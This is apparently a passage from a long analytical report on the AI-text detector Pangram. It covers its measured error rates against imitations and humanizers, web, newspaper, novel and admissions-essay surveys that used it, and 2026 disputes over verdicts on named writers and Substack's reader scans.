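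Epoch AI ran the passages through the versions of Pangram (3.3.2), GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. The table gives the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged and the share of AI passages that it failed to label "AI".

| Text | Detector | All | Blogs | Fiction | Science | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | | | |
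| | GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | | | |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 1% | 10% | 1% | | | |
| Plain AI, missed | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation, missed | Pangram | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| | GPTZero | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| | Originality.ai | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% | 12% | 27% | 14% |

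Pangram caught every plain AI text but missed 30 of the 297 imitations. GPTZero missed 32, which is too close to favor either detector on this test. Originality.ai was clearly worse. It missed 53 imitations and falsely flagged human writing 19 times, 16 of them on fiction.

More than half of Pangram's misses came from one combination of model and genre. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini, and only 14 of the other 264 imitations, or about 5%. All three detectors had most trouble with science:

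| Scientific imitations missed | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 12% | 15% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 15% | 21% | 36% |
| Originality.ai | 21% | 39% | 27% |

Each figure in this second table is based on 33 passages, so one passage changes it by three percentage points. Perhaps writers have less room for a personal style in scientific prose, which would give a detector less evidence to use.

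Pangram gave 12 of its 30 missed imitations a "mixed" verdict, and GPTZero did the same for 6 of its 32. If a mixed verdict counts as a catch, Pangram's miss rate falls to 6.1% and GPTZero's to 8.8%. Neither detector called any of the human passages mixed, so this rule added no false accusations in this test, though it did in the study of admissions essays.

Pangram had already worked on this weakness and reported that version 3.3 brought a threefold improvement on its internal set of texts from chatbots that users had told to avoid detection. Epoch AI's result therefore includes that improvement. It is also in line with a result from January 2025, when an older version caught 90% of disguised o1-Pro articles.

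Because of these misses, a "human" verdict is weaker evidence than an "AI" verdict. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 are AI imitations of scientific prose. At its miss rate of 25%, Pangram would label 25 of the imitations human, along with the 900 human manuscripts, so AI would have written nearly 3% of the manuscripts labelled human.

### Text from humanizers

Humanizers are commercial tools that disguise AI text, and test results vary more for their output than for any other kind of writing. The Decoder reports Pangram's claim that version 4 catches "the AI component" in 98.83% of texts from 13 common humanizers. A month later, Karr and colleagues published a test of version 3.2. They put all their AI-refined and AI-written abstracts through one commercial humanizer, and Pangram missed 98.5% of the older abstracts and 96.6% of the recent ones.

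| Published | Tested by | Pangram version | Texts | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Pangram | Before retraining | Humanized AI text | 73.07% |
| January 2025 | Pangram | After retraining | Humanized AI text | 93.66% |
| March 2026 | Saha and colleagues | 3.0 | AI peer reviews, one humanizer | 44.6% as AI, 48.2% as mixed |
| July 2026 | Pangram | 4 | Texts from 13 humanizers | 98.83% |
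| August 2026 | Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | AI abstracts, one humanizer | 1.5% to 3.4% |

Some of these results depend on what counts as a detection. In Saha and colleagues' test, the detection rate is 92.8% if "mixed" verdicts count and 44.6% if they don't. Pangram's phrase about the AI component suggests that the company counts them. But version 3.2 did poorly on the recent humanized abstracts under either rule. Its average score was only 0.03 to 0.04, so it evidently classified nearly all of them as human writing.

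Averaging over 13 humanizers doesn't explain the conflict either. If each contributed the same number of texts, an overall detection rate of 98.83% means that Pangram missed at most about 15% of the texts from any one of them. A humanizer that got 96% of its texts past the detector would have pulled the average below 93%. So either version 4 handles the humanizer in Karr and colleagues' study far better than version 3.2 did, or Pangram's test didn't include that product in the form the study used.

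The humanizer had probably improved. Some months earlier, Saha and colleagues used a humanizer from the same company, and GPTZero still flagged 86.7% of its output as AI. In the August study, GPTZero missed 96%. Both detectors went from catching most of the humanized text to catching almost none, and a change in the humanizer is a more likely cause than a sudden decline in two rival products. The studies also used different kinds of writing and perhaps different settings, which could explain some of the change. The humanizer's maker promises a refund if a detector flags its output, so the company has a direct reason to keep up with new detectors.

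Pangram's own statements fit this account. In January 2025, after auditing 19 humanizers and retraining its model, Pangram reported a catch rate of 93.66%, against 34.53% for GPTZero. In February 2026 Thai wrote that a wider variety of humanizers had appeared and that Pangram was still working to improve detection. In May the company said that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2. If so, version 3.2 must have missed at least half of them in Pangram's own test.

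The catch rate had therefore fallen a long way in little more than a year, at least on the humanizers that Pangram chose to test. The 98.83% may well be accurate for the humanizers of July 2026, but it could fall too. Running version 4 on Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts would show how much of the gap Pangram has closed.

Pangram (2025) said it does not catch all humanized text because it refuses to accept more false positives. Results also differ between humanizers, and Pangram did much better against StealthGPT in the 2025 comparison of four detectors. The humanized abstracts in the August study were 27% longer on average and used a less varied vocabulary. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

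Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. That holds for their abstracts under version 3.2, if a refined abstract counts as honest editing. Among the peer reviews, however, Pangram called only 3% of the polished ones AI, against 44.6% of the humanized AI-generated ones. When honestly polished reviews were also humanized, the share called AI rose slightly with Pangram, from 3.0% to 3.6%, and sharply with GPTZero, from 3.0% to 65.6%.

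### A test built around a weakness

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, had run its own test by June 2026. Its reporter first looked for a kind of AI text that Pangram handled badly, then produced more of it. Pangram classified 86% of these 588 samples as human-written. Small changes to short passages could also reverse its classification.

The 86% shows that one person could find a serious weakness within a few days, without access to the model's internals. Someone submitting a suspicious essay needs only one such weakness to avoid detection, so Pangram has to find and fix them all. The figure is not an estimate of how much AI writing Pangram misses in ordinary use, because the reporter selected for cases where the detector failed.

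After testing 2,154 samples in total, the reporter was still "relatively impressed" by how well Pangram withstood attack. The reporter worried more that people treat its verdicts as final instead of as one part of an investigation.

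## Large surveys that used the detector

In a survey, researchers run a detector over thousands or millions of texts to estimate how much of the collection AI wrote. Unlike in a controlled test, they don't know who wrote each text, so they can't check the individual verdicts, but they can estimate how often the detector errs and adjust the total.

### Two separate estimates for the web

In August 2026, Pew Research Center, an American organisation best known for its opinion polls, published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive. They scored the pages with Open Pangram, the larger of the two EditLens models that Pangram released for research, and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages from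 July 2026.

Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot have a publication date, and those pages may not be typical of the web.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an October 2026 study by different researchers, cites Pew's survey as earlier work. The two are easy to confuse because both use Common Crawl and Open Pangram.

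| | Bestvater and colleagues | *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 490,000 | 5,118,347 |
| Languages | English | All |
| Period | January 2021 to July 2026 | January 2019 to August 2026 |
| Main detector | Open Pangram | Open Pangram, with Binoculars on pages containing English |
| Commercial version used as a check | Pangram 3.3 | Pangram 4 |
| Corrected for detector errors | No | Yes |
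| Latest AI share, all pages | Not measured | 23.6% |
| Latest AI share, English pages | 10% | 32.8% |

The estimates for English pages differ by a factor of three. One reason is that the October study left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages. Its researchers calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if these were included. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it, so the exclusion explains only part of the gap. The two teams also used different score thresholds for counting a page as AI.

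The studies agree much better on when AI text increased and where it is most common than on how much of it there is. In both, AI text has risen steeply since late 2022 and is far more common on .com pages than on .edu or .gov pages. In the October study, the share of AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. AI text was also more common on obscure websites (27.5% of pages) than on the few hundred that other sites link to most (11.6%).

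Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram 3.3 as well, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most pages are human-written and two detectors can agree on those easily. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only 0.61:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

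These figures imply that chance agreement was about 90% and that each model flagged roughly 5% of the pages. The models disagreed on 4% of all pages, so if they flagged equal numbers, more than a third of each model's flags (about 2% of all pages) were on pages the other classified as human. Their totals were still close, partly because Pew had chosen its threshold to match Pangram 3.3. A survey can therefore give a reasonable average even if many of its verdicts on single pages are wrong.

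### Checking the detector on old pages

Researchers can measure false positives by running a detector on control texts, meaning texts known to predate the spread of chatbots in late 2022. Nearly every flag on such a text is an error. If the controls come from the same source as the rest of the survey, they also show how the detector performs on that kind of writing.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used 30 web snapshots from before 2022 as controls. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on standard test texts, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those snapshots and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the model was reacting to page templates rather than the writing.

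The 20,100 old pages were a random sample of 670 from each of these snapshots. Pangram 4 flagged only two of them, or about one in 10,000. Open Pangram flagged 1,593, or 7.9%, but neither of the two that Pangram 4 flagged. If Open Pangram had been detecting early machine-written pages, Pangram 4 should have caught many of them too, so the 1,593 flags are almost certainly errors.

Pangram 4's result is the best outside support for the company's advertised false positive rate, although Pangram covered at least part of the cost with research credits. The researchers say the company did not direct their decisions or see the paper before its release. The age of the pages is a more serious limitation. Pangram may have trained on some of them, and people may have picked up phrases from chatbots since then, in which case the false positive rate on new human writing would be higher.

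A false positive rate measured in one survey doesn't necessarily apply to another, even when both use the same model. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of the English-only controls in the October study. The teams used different thresholds and prepared the text differently, so each needed its own controls.

### From the observed share to the true one

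Suppose that a detector flags a share q of a collection, of which AI really wrote a share t. With f and m for the false positive and false negative rates, as before, the flags consist of the AI texts it catches and the human texts it gets wrong:

q = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (q − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose the observed share is 10%, the false positive rate is 2% and the false negative rate is 20%. The true share is then (0.10 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.78, or about 10.3%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In a collection of 10,000 pages, the detector would miss about 205 of 1,026 AI pages and wrongly flag about 179 of 8,974 human ones. It would flag 1,000 pages in total, which is close to the true number of AI pages, but about 18% of those flags would be false.

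The errors don't always cancel, as these other invented cases show. Each starts from the same observed share of 10%.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 10.3% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 4.5% | 20% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 64% | 23.5% |

The open model caught only 36.3% of the AI writing in the non-English test, where Pangram 4 caught 71%, so a false negative rate of about 64% is realistic for it outside English. A survey that applied the English error rates to other languages would badly underestimate how much of their text is AI writing. In the October study, the corrected estimate for pages with no English was 17.0%, but it ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under other reasonable assumptions. The estimate for English-only pages varied by less than 1.5 percentage points.

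The October researchers used a more elaborate version of the correction, a statistical model that estimates the AI share and the error rates together. It lets the false positive rate vary with language, length and type of website. The main difficulty is the lack of control pages from 2026. When a detector flags more pages than before, either AI wrote more of them or the detector is making more mistakes on human writing, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell which.

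The researchers assumed that the detector's error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. On that assumption, the AI share in August 2026 was between 22.9% and 24.4%. When they let the false positive rate drift gradually in a trial run on part of the data, the share at the end of the period ranged from 9% to 22%. They consider the gradual version unreliable because a drifting false positive rate could account for almost any rise, and they describe their main estimate as conditional on the single change. The narrow range therefore excludes the largest source of uncertainty, which is how the error rates changed over time.

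Binoculars was meant to provide a second, independent reading, but it did barely better than chance on real web pages and flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The 24% estimate therefore depends almost entirely on one free model, Open Pangram, with a correction for the errors it often made on old pages.

### Newspapers

Pangram employees co-wrote *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram 2.0 labelled 5.2% of the articles AI and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%. That share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages.

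The researchers tested whether machine translation could explain the language gap, since the detector might mistake translated human articles for AI writing. They used GPT-4.1 to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. The translations got lower AI scores than the originals on average, so translation was more likely to hide AI use than to create false flags.

As controls, the researchers used 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Pangram flagged five, or 0.10%, counting mixed labels. This is a hundred times the 0.001% rate the company had reported for news text, though opinion pieces are a different kind of writing and the company may not have counted mixed labels.

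An error rate of 0.10% has little effect on the overall result, because only about 1% of the flags would be false positives. It matters more where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged about 72 (0.71%) of 10,129 news articles in the same three newspapers. At a 0.10% error rate, about ten of those flags, or one in seven, would be false. The controls provide little evidence about small local papers, whose weather and sports reports often follow a template.

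A check that didn't involve a detector gives the labels some support. The researchers fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI and 100 labelled human, and found invented claims in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. Pangram was evidently separating two different kinds of article, even if some individual labels were wrong.

The researchers also examined 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. This supports the commercial case for detection better than the 9.1% figure does, because readers would have much less need for a detector if most publishers disclosed their AI use.

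### Self-published novels

In July 2026, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues reported in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* on 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, that appeared as e-books on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the novels carried a disclosure about whether it contained AI text. The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram 3.3 chapter by chapter and calculated the share of passages that it labeled as anything other than human.

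| Share of passages not labelled human | Share of books | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% |

The sales figures cover each book's first three months and any advance orders. By the second quarter of 2026, the highest group's share of all sales in the sample had reached about 20%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the books in the highest group as having "substantial AI text". But Pangram 3.3 also labels passages as lightly or moderately AI-assisted, and the researchers counted those passages in full as AI text. A book whose author wrote every chapter and had a chatbot polish the prose could therefore be in the same group as one that a chatbot wrote from a one-line premise. The survey shows that AI contributed to many of these novels, but not that it wrote a fifth of them.

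The middle group probably includes some novels written without any AI, because a long text gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. If a novel has 200 passages and Pangram wrongly labels one human passage in 2,500, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − (1 − 1/2,500)²⁰⁰, or about 8%. Isolated errors could hardly push a book past 25%, but an author whose style resembles a chatbot's might get many false labels in one book.

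The sample has no books from before ChatGPT, but its earliest ones work as a rough control. Books with no flagged passages accounted for nearly all sales in early 2023, when few people could have finished and published a novel with a chatbot. If Pangram often mistook formulaic romance or fantasy for AI writing, it should have flagged many of these early books.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that, in seven of eight genres, books with no AI text earned less in their first months if they came out in 2025 rather than 2023. They attribute the drop to competition from AI books but acknowledge that the comparison can't prove it. One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data, and publishers have an interest in the answer because harm to the market is a central issue in copyright suits against AI developers. If the explanation is right, authors and booksellers also have a financial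 reason to want a reliable detector.

### Admissions essays and the mixed label

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. The programme had banned AI from its essays since 2023. The paper uses GPTZero for its main results and Pangram 3.1 as a check. GPTZero labelled at least one essay as AI-written, with high confidence, for 56% of 2025 applicants, and Pangram did so for 46%.

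The applications from 2020 to 2022 serve as controls, because the last deadline in that period was the day after ChatGPT's release. They make it possible to see what happens when researchers count Pangram's mixed label as AI:

| Year | Essays labelled AI | Essays labelled AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 7.4% | 27.5% |
| 2024 | 17.8% | 40.7% |
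| 2025 | 23.2% | 34.5% |

Including mixed labels produced more than ten times as many false positives. The effect was larger for applicants than for individual essays because each applicant submitted at least five. In the control years, Pangram labelled at least one essay AI for at most 0.5% of applicants, and at least one essay AI or mixed for 6.3% to 11.9%.

The direction of the latest trend also depends on which labels are counted. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of essays labelled AI rose from 17.8% to 23.2%, while the share labelled AI or mixed fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. Subtracting the false positives doesn't remove this conflict, because they amount to less than three percentage points. Perhaps fewer applicants used AI for part of an essay, or Pangram 3.1 was worse at recognising edits by newer chatbots. GPTZero's figures rose with or without the mixed essays, which gives some reason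 to suspect Pangram's detector.

How researchers prepare the text also affects the result. Before the final scan, the team had an AI model strip out headers, essay questions and stray formatting. This changed the label of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those went from AI to another label. A university that scanned the files as submitted would have labeled more essays as AI.

The programme did not use a detector, but among otherwise similar applicants, each essay that Pangram labelled AI was associated with a 1.6 percentage point lower chance of admission. The result for GPTZero was almost the same. This comparison is fairly robust to occasional wrong labels, which would mostly make the two groups look more alike.

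### Peer reviews

Surveys of peer reviews have relied less on Pangram. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Russo and colleagues ran GPTZero on reviews for a large machine learning conference. They subtracted its false positive rate but did not adjust for missed AI text, so their result is a lower bound. Liang and colleagues estimated the AI share from changes in how often certain words appeared, without labelling individual reviews. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* cites an audit by Evanko and Natale that applied Pangram to cancer research and looked at both authors and reviewers.

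The mixed label would be a particular problem in a survey of reviews. Suppose every reviewer at a conference wrote their own review and then had a chatbot polish the wording. At the rates Saha and colleagues measured, a survey would put the AI share at about 3% if it excluded mixed labels and about 25% if it included them, although no reviewer had let a chatbot judge a paper.

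## Disputed verdicts on named writers

One wrong label barely changes the total in a survey, but a wrong verdict published about a named author's work can lose that author a contract or a reputation. Four disputes in 2026 show what a publisher, a prize foundation, a newspaper and an online platform did with Pangram's verdicts.

Disputes can't show how often Pangram is wrong, because they are not a random sample of its verdicts. People tend to scan a text when they suspect it or when its author is well known. A scan that finds no AI writing rarely makes the news, and neither does a false flag on an unknown author. Some authors who used AI will deny it, and others will say nothing. Often only the author knows how a text was written, so even a complete list of disputes would not yield an error rate.

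### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette Book Group acquired the rights, released the book in Britain that November and planned an American edition for 2026, according to Wikipedia's article on *Shy Girl*. Readers online said parts of it sounded like a chatbot. One long YouTube video listed words the novel repeats unusually often, such as "sharp", which appears 159 times, but this is weak evidence without counts from comparable horror novels. In January 2026 Max Spero ran the text through Pangram and said publicly that the detector had found AI writing in it.

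Somers's *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (2026) reports that the New York Times then approached Hachette with its own evidence that AI had largely written the novel. A day later, on 19 March, Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold about 1,800 print copies. Its imprint Orbit had first reviewed the text, according to *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hachette Book Group shelves “Shy Girl” horror novel* (2026) quotes a Hachette spokeswoman as saying that the company requires original work and asks authors to disclose any use of AI. The New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, wrote that this was apparently the first time a major publisher had withdrawn a commercial novel over evidence of AI use.

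Ballard denies using AI herself. She says that an editor introduced AI-generated changes and that she would take legal action against that person. Pangram can't test this account, because the wording would be the same whoever pasted it in. A publisher may hold the author responsible either way, but the difference matters a great deal to her reputation. Drafts from before the editor's work, or messages between her and the editor, would be much better evidence than another scan.

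A blogger quoted in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) complained that Hachette had cancelled Ballard "without a chance to defend herself". The announcement came one day after the newspaper made contact, which somewhat supports the complaint, but Hachette may have started its review earlier, since readers had been complaining for months.

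### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", as Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) recounts. The literary magazine Granta published the story. Readers soon pointed to phrases they associated with chatbots and to Pangram's verdict that the story was AI-generated.

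A reporter for The Independent got the same verdict while reporting *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. Pangram's analysis flagged the group of three in "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa" as a common AI pattern. Human authors also write in threes, so the phrase can't show that the verdict was right. QuillBot, a rival detector, put the likelihood that AI wrote the story at zero percent, and another tool rated it entirely human. Those results don't settle the matter either, unless we know how often the tools miss AI fiction.

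Sigrid Rausing, Granta's publisher, said the magazine had no part in choosing the winners. She showed the story to Claude, which answered that a human had almost certainly not produced it unaided. But Rausing herself said, "We don't yet know, and perhaps we never will know," according to *Doubts Raised Over Winner of Short Story Prize*.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. It interviewed all the regional winners about how they had written their stories, and examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On 22 June its director-general announced that the foundation was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write their stories (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Nazir's story later won the overall prize.

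The foundation didn't run an AI detector, partly because of concerns about consent and ownership when uploading unpublished work. That reason hardly applies to stories that Granta had already published. Its other reason, that a detector's result can't be conclusive on its own, is stronger. The foundation was reviewing its own prize, and its statement describes the drafts without reproducing them. But unlike anyone who scanned the published version, it had seen how the stories developed, so its finding deserves more weight than the score. If the finding is correct, Pangram's verdict on the story was a false positive.

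The advertised error rate isn't enough to reject the foundation's conclusion, because no large outside test covers stories like Nazir's. *Frontier models need only one text* defends Granta's decision to ask Claude as "just a few months early", since newer chatbots can match Pangram. But high average accuracy doesn't establish that Claude's answer about this story was right, and the paper also notes that Nazir was cleared.

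Granta changed its editorial policy after the affair. Farook thanked the magazine for publishing the winners for more than a decade and wrote of looking forward to new platforms, which suggests the arrangement is over. The foundation has also begun discussing with other organisations how literary prizes might use AI checkers.

### The Berkeley op-ed

On 15 August 2026 the San Francisco Standard published an op-ed by Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. She argued that the university was admitting students who could not do middle-school mathematics and should bring back standardised admissions tests. According to *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders, 2026), part of her case was that applicants now use AI to write their essays.

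Berkeley's student newspaper, the Daily Californian, ran the op-ed through Pangram and reported a score of 33%. A law professor's post about the result got nearly three million views, according to The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*. Pangram normally reports how much of a text it assigns to each label, so the score would mean that it classed about a third of the op-ed as AI-generated or AI-assisted and the rest as human. The Next Web, however, described the score as a probability estimate.

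Stankova said she used AI to help edit the piece. She estimated that it took several hundred hours of work, about 80 of them her own. In an email quoted in Grey Enlightenment's *AI-assisted writing is common because writing is hard*, she described three weeks of drafts and meetings with colleagues and journalists. The score is a combined figure that includes AI-assisted text, so it is compatible with both her account and heavier AI use.

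The newspaper found no fault with Stankova. A spokesperson said that AI may assist with writing as long as humans stand behind every article. Hannes Bajohr, a Berkeley scholar who studies machine authorship, objected that using AI without telling readers "seems like deception". His requirement is stricter than the newspaper's, and a detector can't determine which is right. The op-ed stayed up, but by the end of August neither Stankova nor the Standard had said whether they would add a disclosure.

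Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard economist, made a similar admission that same month, with a different result. He had used AI to shorten an essay for the Financial Times, which forbids AI in the writing process. He said he hadn't known about the rule. The newspaper added a note to the essay and began a review. A political scientist had posted a Pangram scan that put the essay above 70%, but the outcome depended on the newspaper's rule and Hausmann's own account.

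The Washington Post also has a strict rule that guest writers must confirm they did not create or manipulate their text with AI. According to *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, the Post declined to comment on 17 guest articles that Pangram had labelled wholly or partly AI. A guest columnist who has a chatbot tighten a draft may therefore be within the rules, face a public note or hear nothing, depending on the newspaper.

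### Substack gives every reader a scanner

Substack's adoption of Pangram put every author on the platform in Stankova's position. Since 4.30pm on 21 July 2026, readers have been able to open a menu on a new post and select "scan for AI text", as McPhee describes in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature* (2026). The scan also works on notes, replies and comments, if they have more than 100 words. It estimates how much of the text a person wrote. Only the reader who asked for the scan sees the result, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*.

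Writers objected at once, for different reasons. Mack Collier, who writes a small newsletter, told his readers that he uses AI because it improves his work and that he would not apologise for it. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, called detectors "wildly inaccurate" and warned that one false accusation could do almost irreversible damage. Both appear in *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, published by 404 Media, which disclosed that it had once sold Pangram an advertisement. A more accurate detector would address Lemee's objection but make things worse for Collier, who objects to the stigma of being correctly labelled.

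These concerns were mostly about what might happen. Straight Arrow's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* noted it was too early to judge how well the scans would work. Substack kept the feature, and in December Stanciuc described the company as a Pangram customer.

### How false flags add up

An author who publishes for years gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. If the false positive rate is f and readers scan n of the author's posts, and if errors are independent, then

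chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written posts, and its errors are independent, a person who writes 500 posts has about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of being falsely flagged at least once. Scanning a million human-written posts would produce about 100 false flags on average.

The result depends heavily on the error rate. At the 0.0041% that Pangram reports for version 4, the author's chance falls to 2% and the platform's total to 41. At 0.1%, the author's chance rises to 39% and the platform's total to 1,000. An older version had that rate on newspaper opinion pieces when "mixed" labels counted as errors. Repeat scans of the same post add little to these figures, since they should all return much the same answer.

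Errors on one author's posts, like those on one student's essays, are unlikely to be independent, because the style stays much the same. A shared genre, template or editor can have a similar effect. An anonymous, undated test, *Is Pangram useful?*, found repeated false flags on short passages by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Its writer concluded that Aquinas would have been accused of cheating after a few dozen short exam answers. The passages had fewer than 60 words, close to Pangram's minimum length, and longer passages produced fewer errors. The test illustrates how errors can cluster on one author's work, but it doesn't provide a usable error rate.

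Suppose 2,000 people each publish 500 posts without using AI, a million in total. The table compares errors spread evenly across everyone with errors that all fall on 20 of them whose style the detector often mistakes for a chatbot's.

| | Same risk for everyone | All errors on 20 authors |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.01% for all | 1% for the 20, zero for the rest |
| Expected false flags | 100 | 100 |
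| Authors flagged at least once | About 98 | About 20 |
| Authors flagged at least twice | About 2 | About 19 |

Both columns have the same average error rate, so a test that reports only the average can't distinguish them. If errors were independent, two false flags on one person would be rare, and a reader could reasonably treat the second as confirmation. But when errors cluster by writer, the second flag may repeat the first mistake. An editor who scans an accused author's older work should therefore include pieces from before ChatGPT. If Pangram flags those too, the author's natural style is the likely cause.

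Critics suspect that second-language writers are one such group. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* quotes a Venezuelan-born academic who said there was evidence of bias against non-native English speakers. That evidence was strong for older detectors but is much weaker for Pangram. According to Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, the blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles that the Pan African Review had published before 2024, and it flagged none. With 150 articles, that result is still consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. It is evidence against a large bias in that journal's essays, but provides little evidence about fiction or unedited student writing.

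### What readers are owed

Spero's case for detection rests on what readers expect. He accepts that AI can be a useful research tool, but if an author has AI write a newsletter, he asked, "why should I read it?" Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, likewise says that the platform doesn't oppose AI assistance. He thinks the harm comes when readers give their attention to what they believe are a person's thoughts, but nobody thought them. According to CJR, he also argued that doubts about whether a person is behind the writing threaten the livelihood of writers, including those who use AI with care.

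Substack has a commercial reason to agree. It is betting that subscribers and sponsors will pay for writing they can verify as human, according to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026). The argument still has merit, because a subscriber who pays for one person's opinions has a fair claim to know whether that person wrote them.

Substack concedes, however, that a scan can show only whether AI shaped the words, not whether real care went into a piece. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes two hypothetical researchers who end up with identical text. One accepted a chatbot's argument without checking it, while the other developed and tested the same argument in a long exchange with a chatbot and then had it write the argument up. No score based on the final text, however accurate, could distinguish the two.

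Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, would prefer authors to explain their own methods. He likes Substack's optional "How I make this" statement, but thinks that a scan starts from suspicion and closes off conversation. He is particularly worried that scans will falsely flag non-native speakers and neurodivergent writers. A candid statement can tell readers more than a score, but his proposal does nothing about authors who aren't candid, and the newspaper survey suggests that few volunteer the information.

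Detection is also more likely to flag some AI users than others. Mor Naaman, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, expects writers to scan their own drafts and work around the result. This is a serious objection because Pangram misses some humanized and imitated text. An author who openly has a chatbot polish a paragraph may get a worse score than one who carefully disguises a wholly generated post.

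*America Has a Pangram Problem*, an article in The Atlantic, argues that a mostly reliable detector may be more dangerous than a broken one. People ignored the detectors of 2023 after they labelled the US Constitution AI-written. They are much more likely to believe Pangram, so they may stop looking for other evidence in the few cases where it is wrong. The danger is greater for readers who forget the base rate, which is the share of the checked texts that are AI-written.

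### Appeals and the advice on scores

Authors have more control on Substack than Ballard had with Hachette. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that they can run Pangram on a draft before publishing it, and can later report a scan as mistaken or remove it. Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* also describes the option to flag or remove results. Authors can turn detection off for a post before or after publishing it. Substack said at launch that the tools do not affect how readers discover posts.

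When an author turns detection off, readers who try to scan the post see the notice "AI detection unavailable", according to the Substack newsletter haverin. Late to the Future complains in *Substack's AI detector isn't broken* that the notice reads like a refusal to testify. An author who objects to the detector on principle thus looks the same as one with something to hide. Removing a scan doesn't help once a reader has posted a screenshot of it elsewhere, as happened with Hausmann's essay.

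Some authors also distrust the appeal itself. In *Why I won’t be using Pangram AI scoring*, Smiley points out that each scan gives Pangram the text, and that reporting an error gives it more. She thinks the company will almost certainly train on this material. Spero has disputed the charge that Pangram "vacuums up" writers' data. A published policy on how long Pangram keeps scanned posts, and whether it trains on them, would do more to settle this than either side's assurances.

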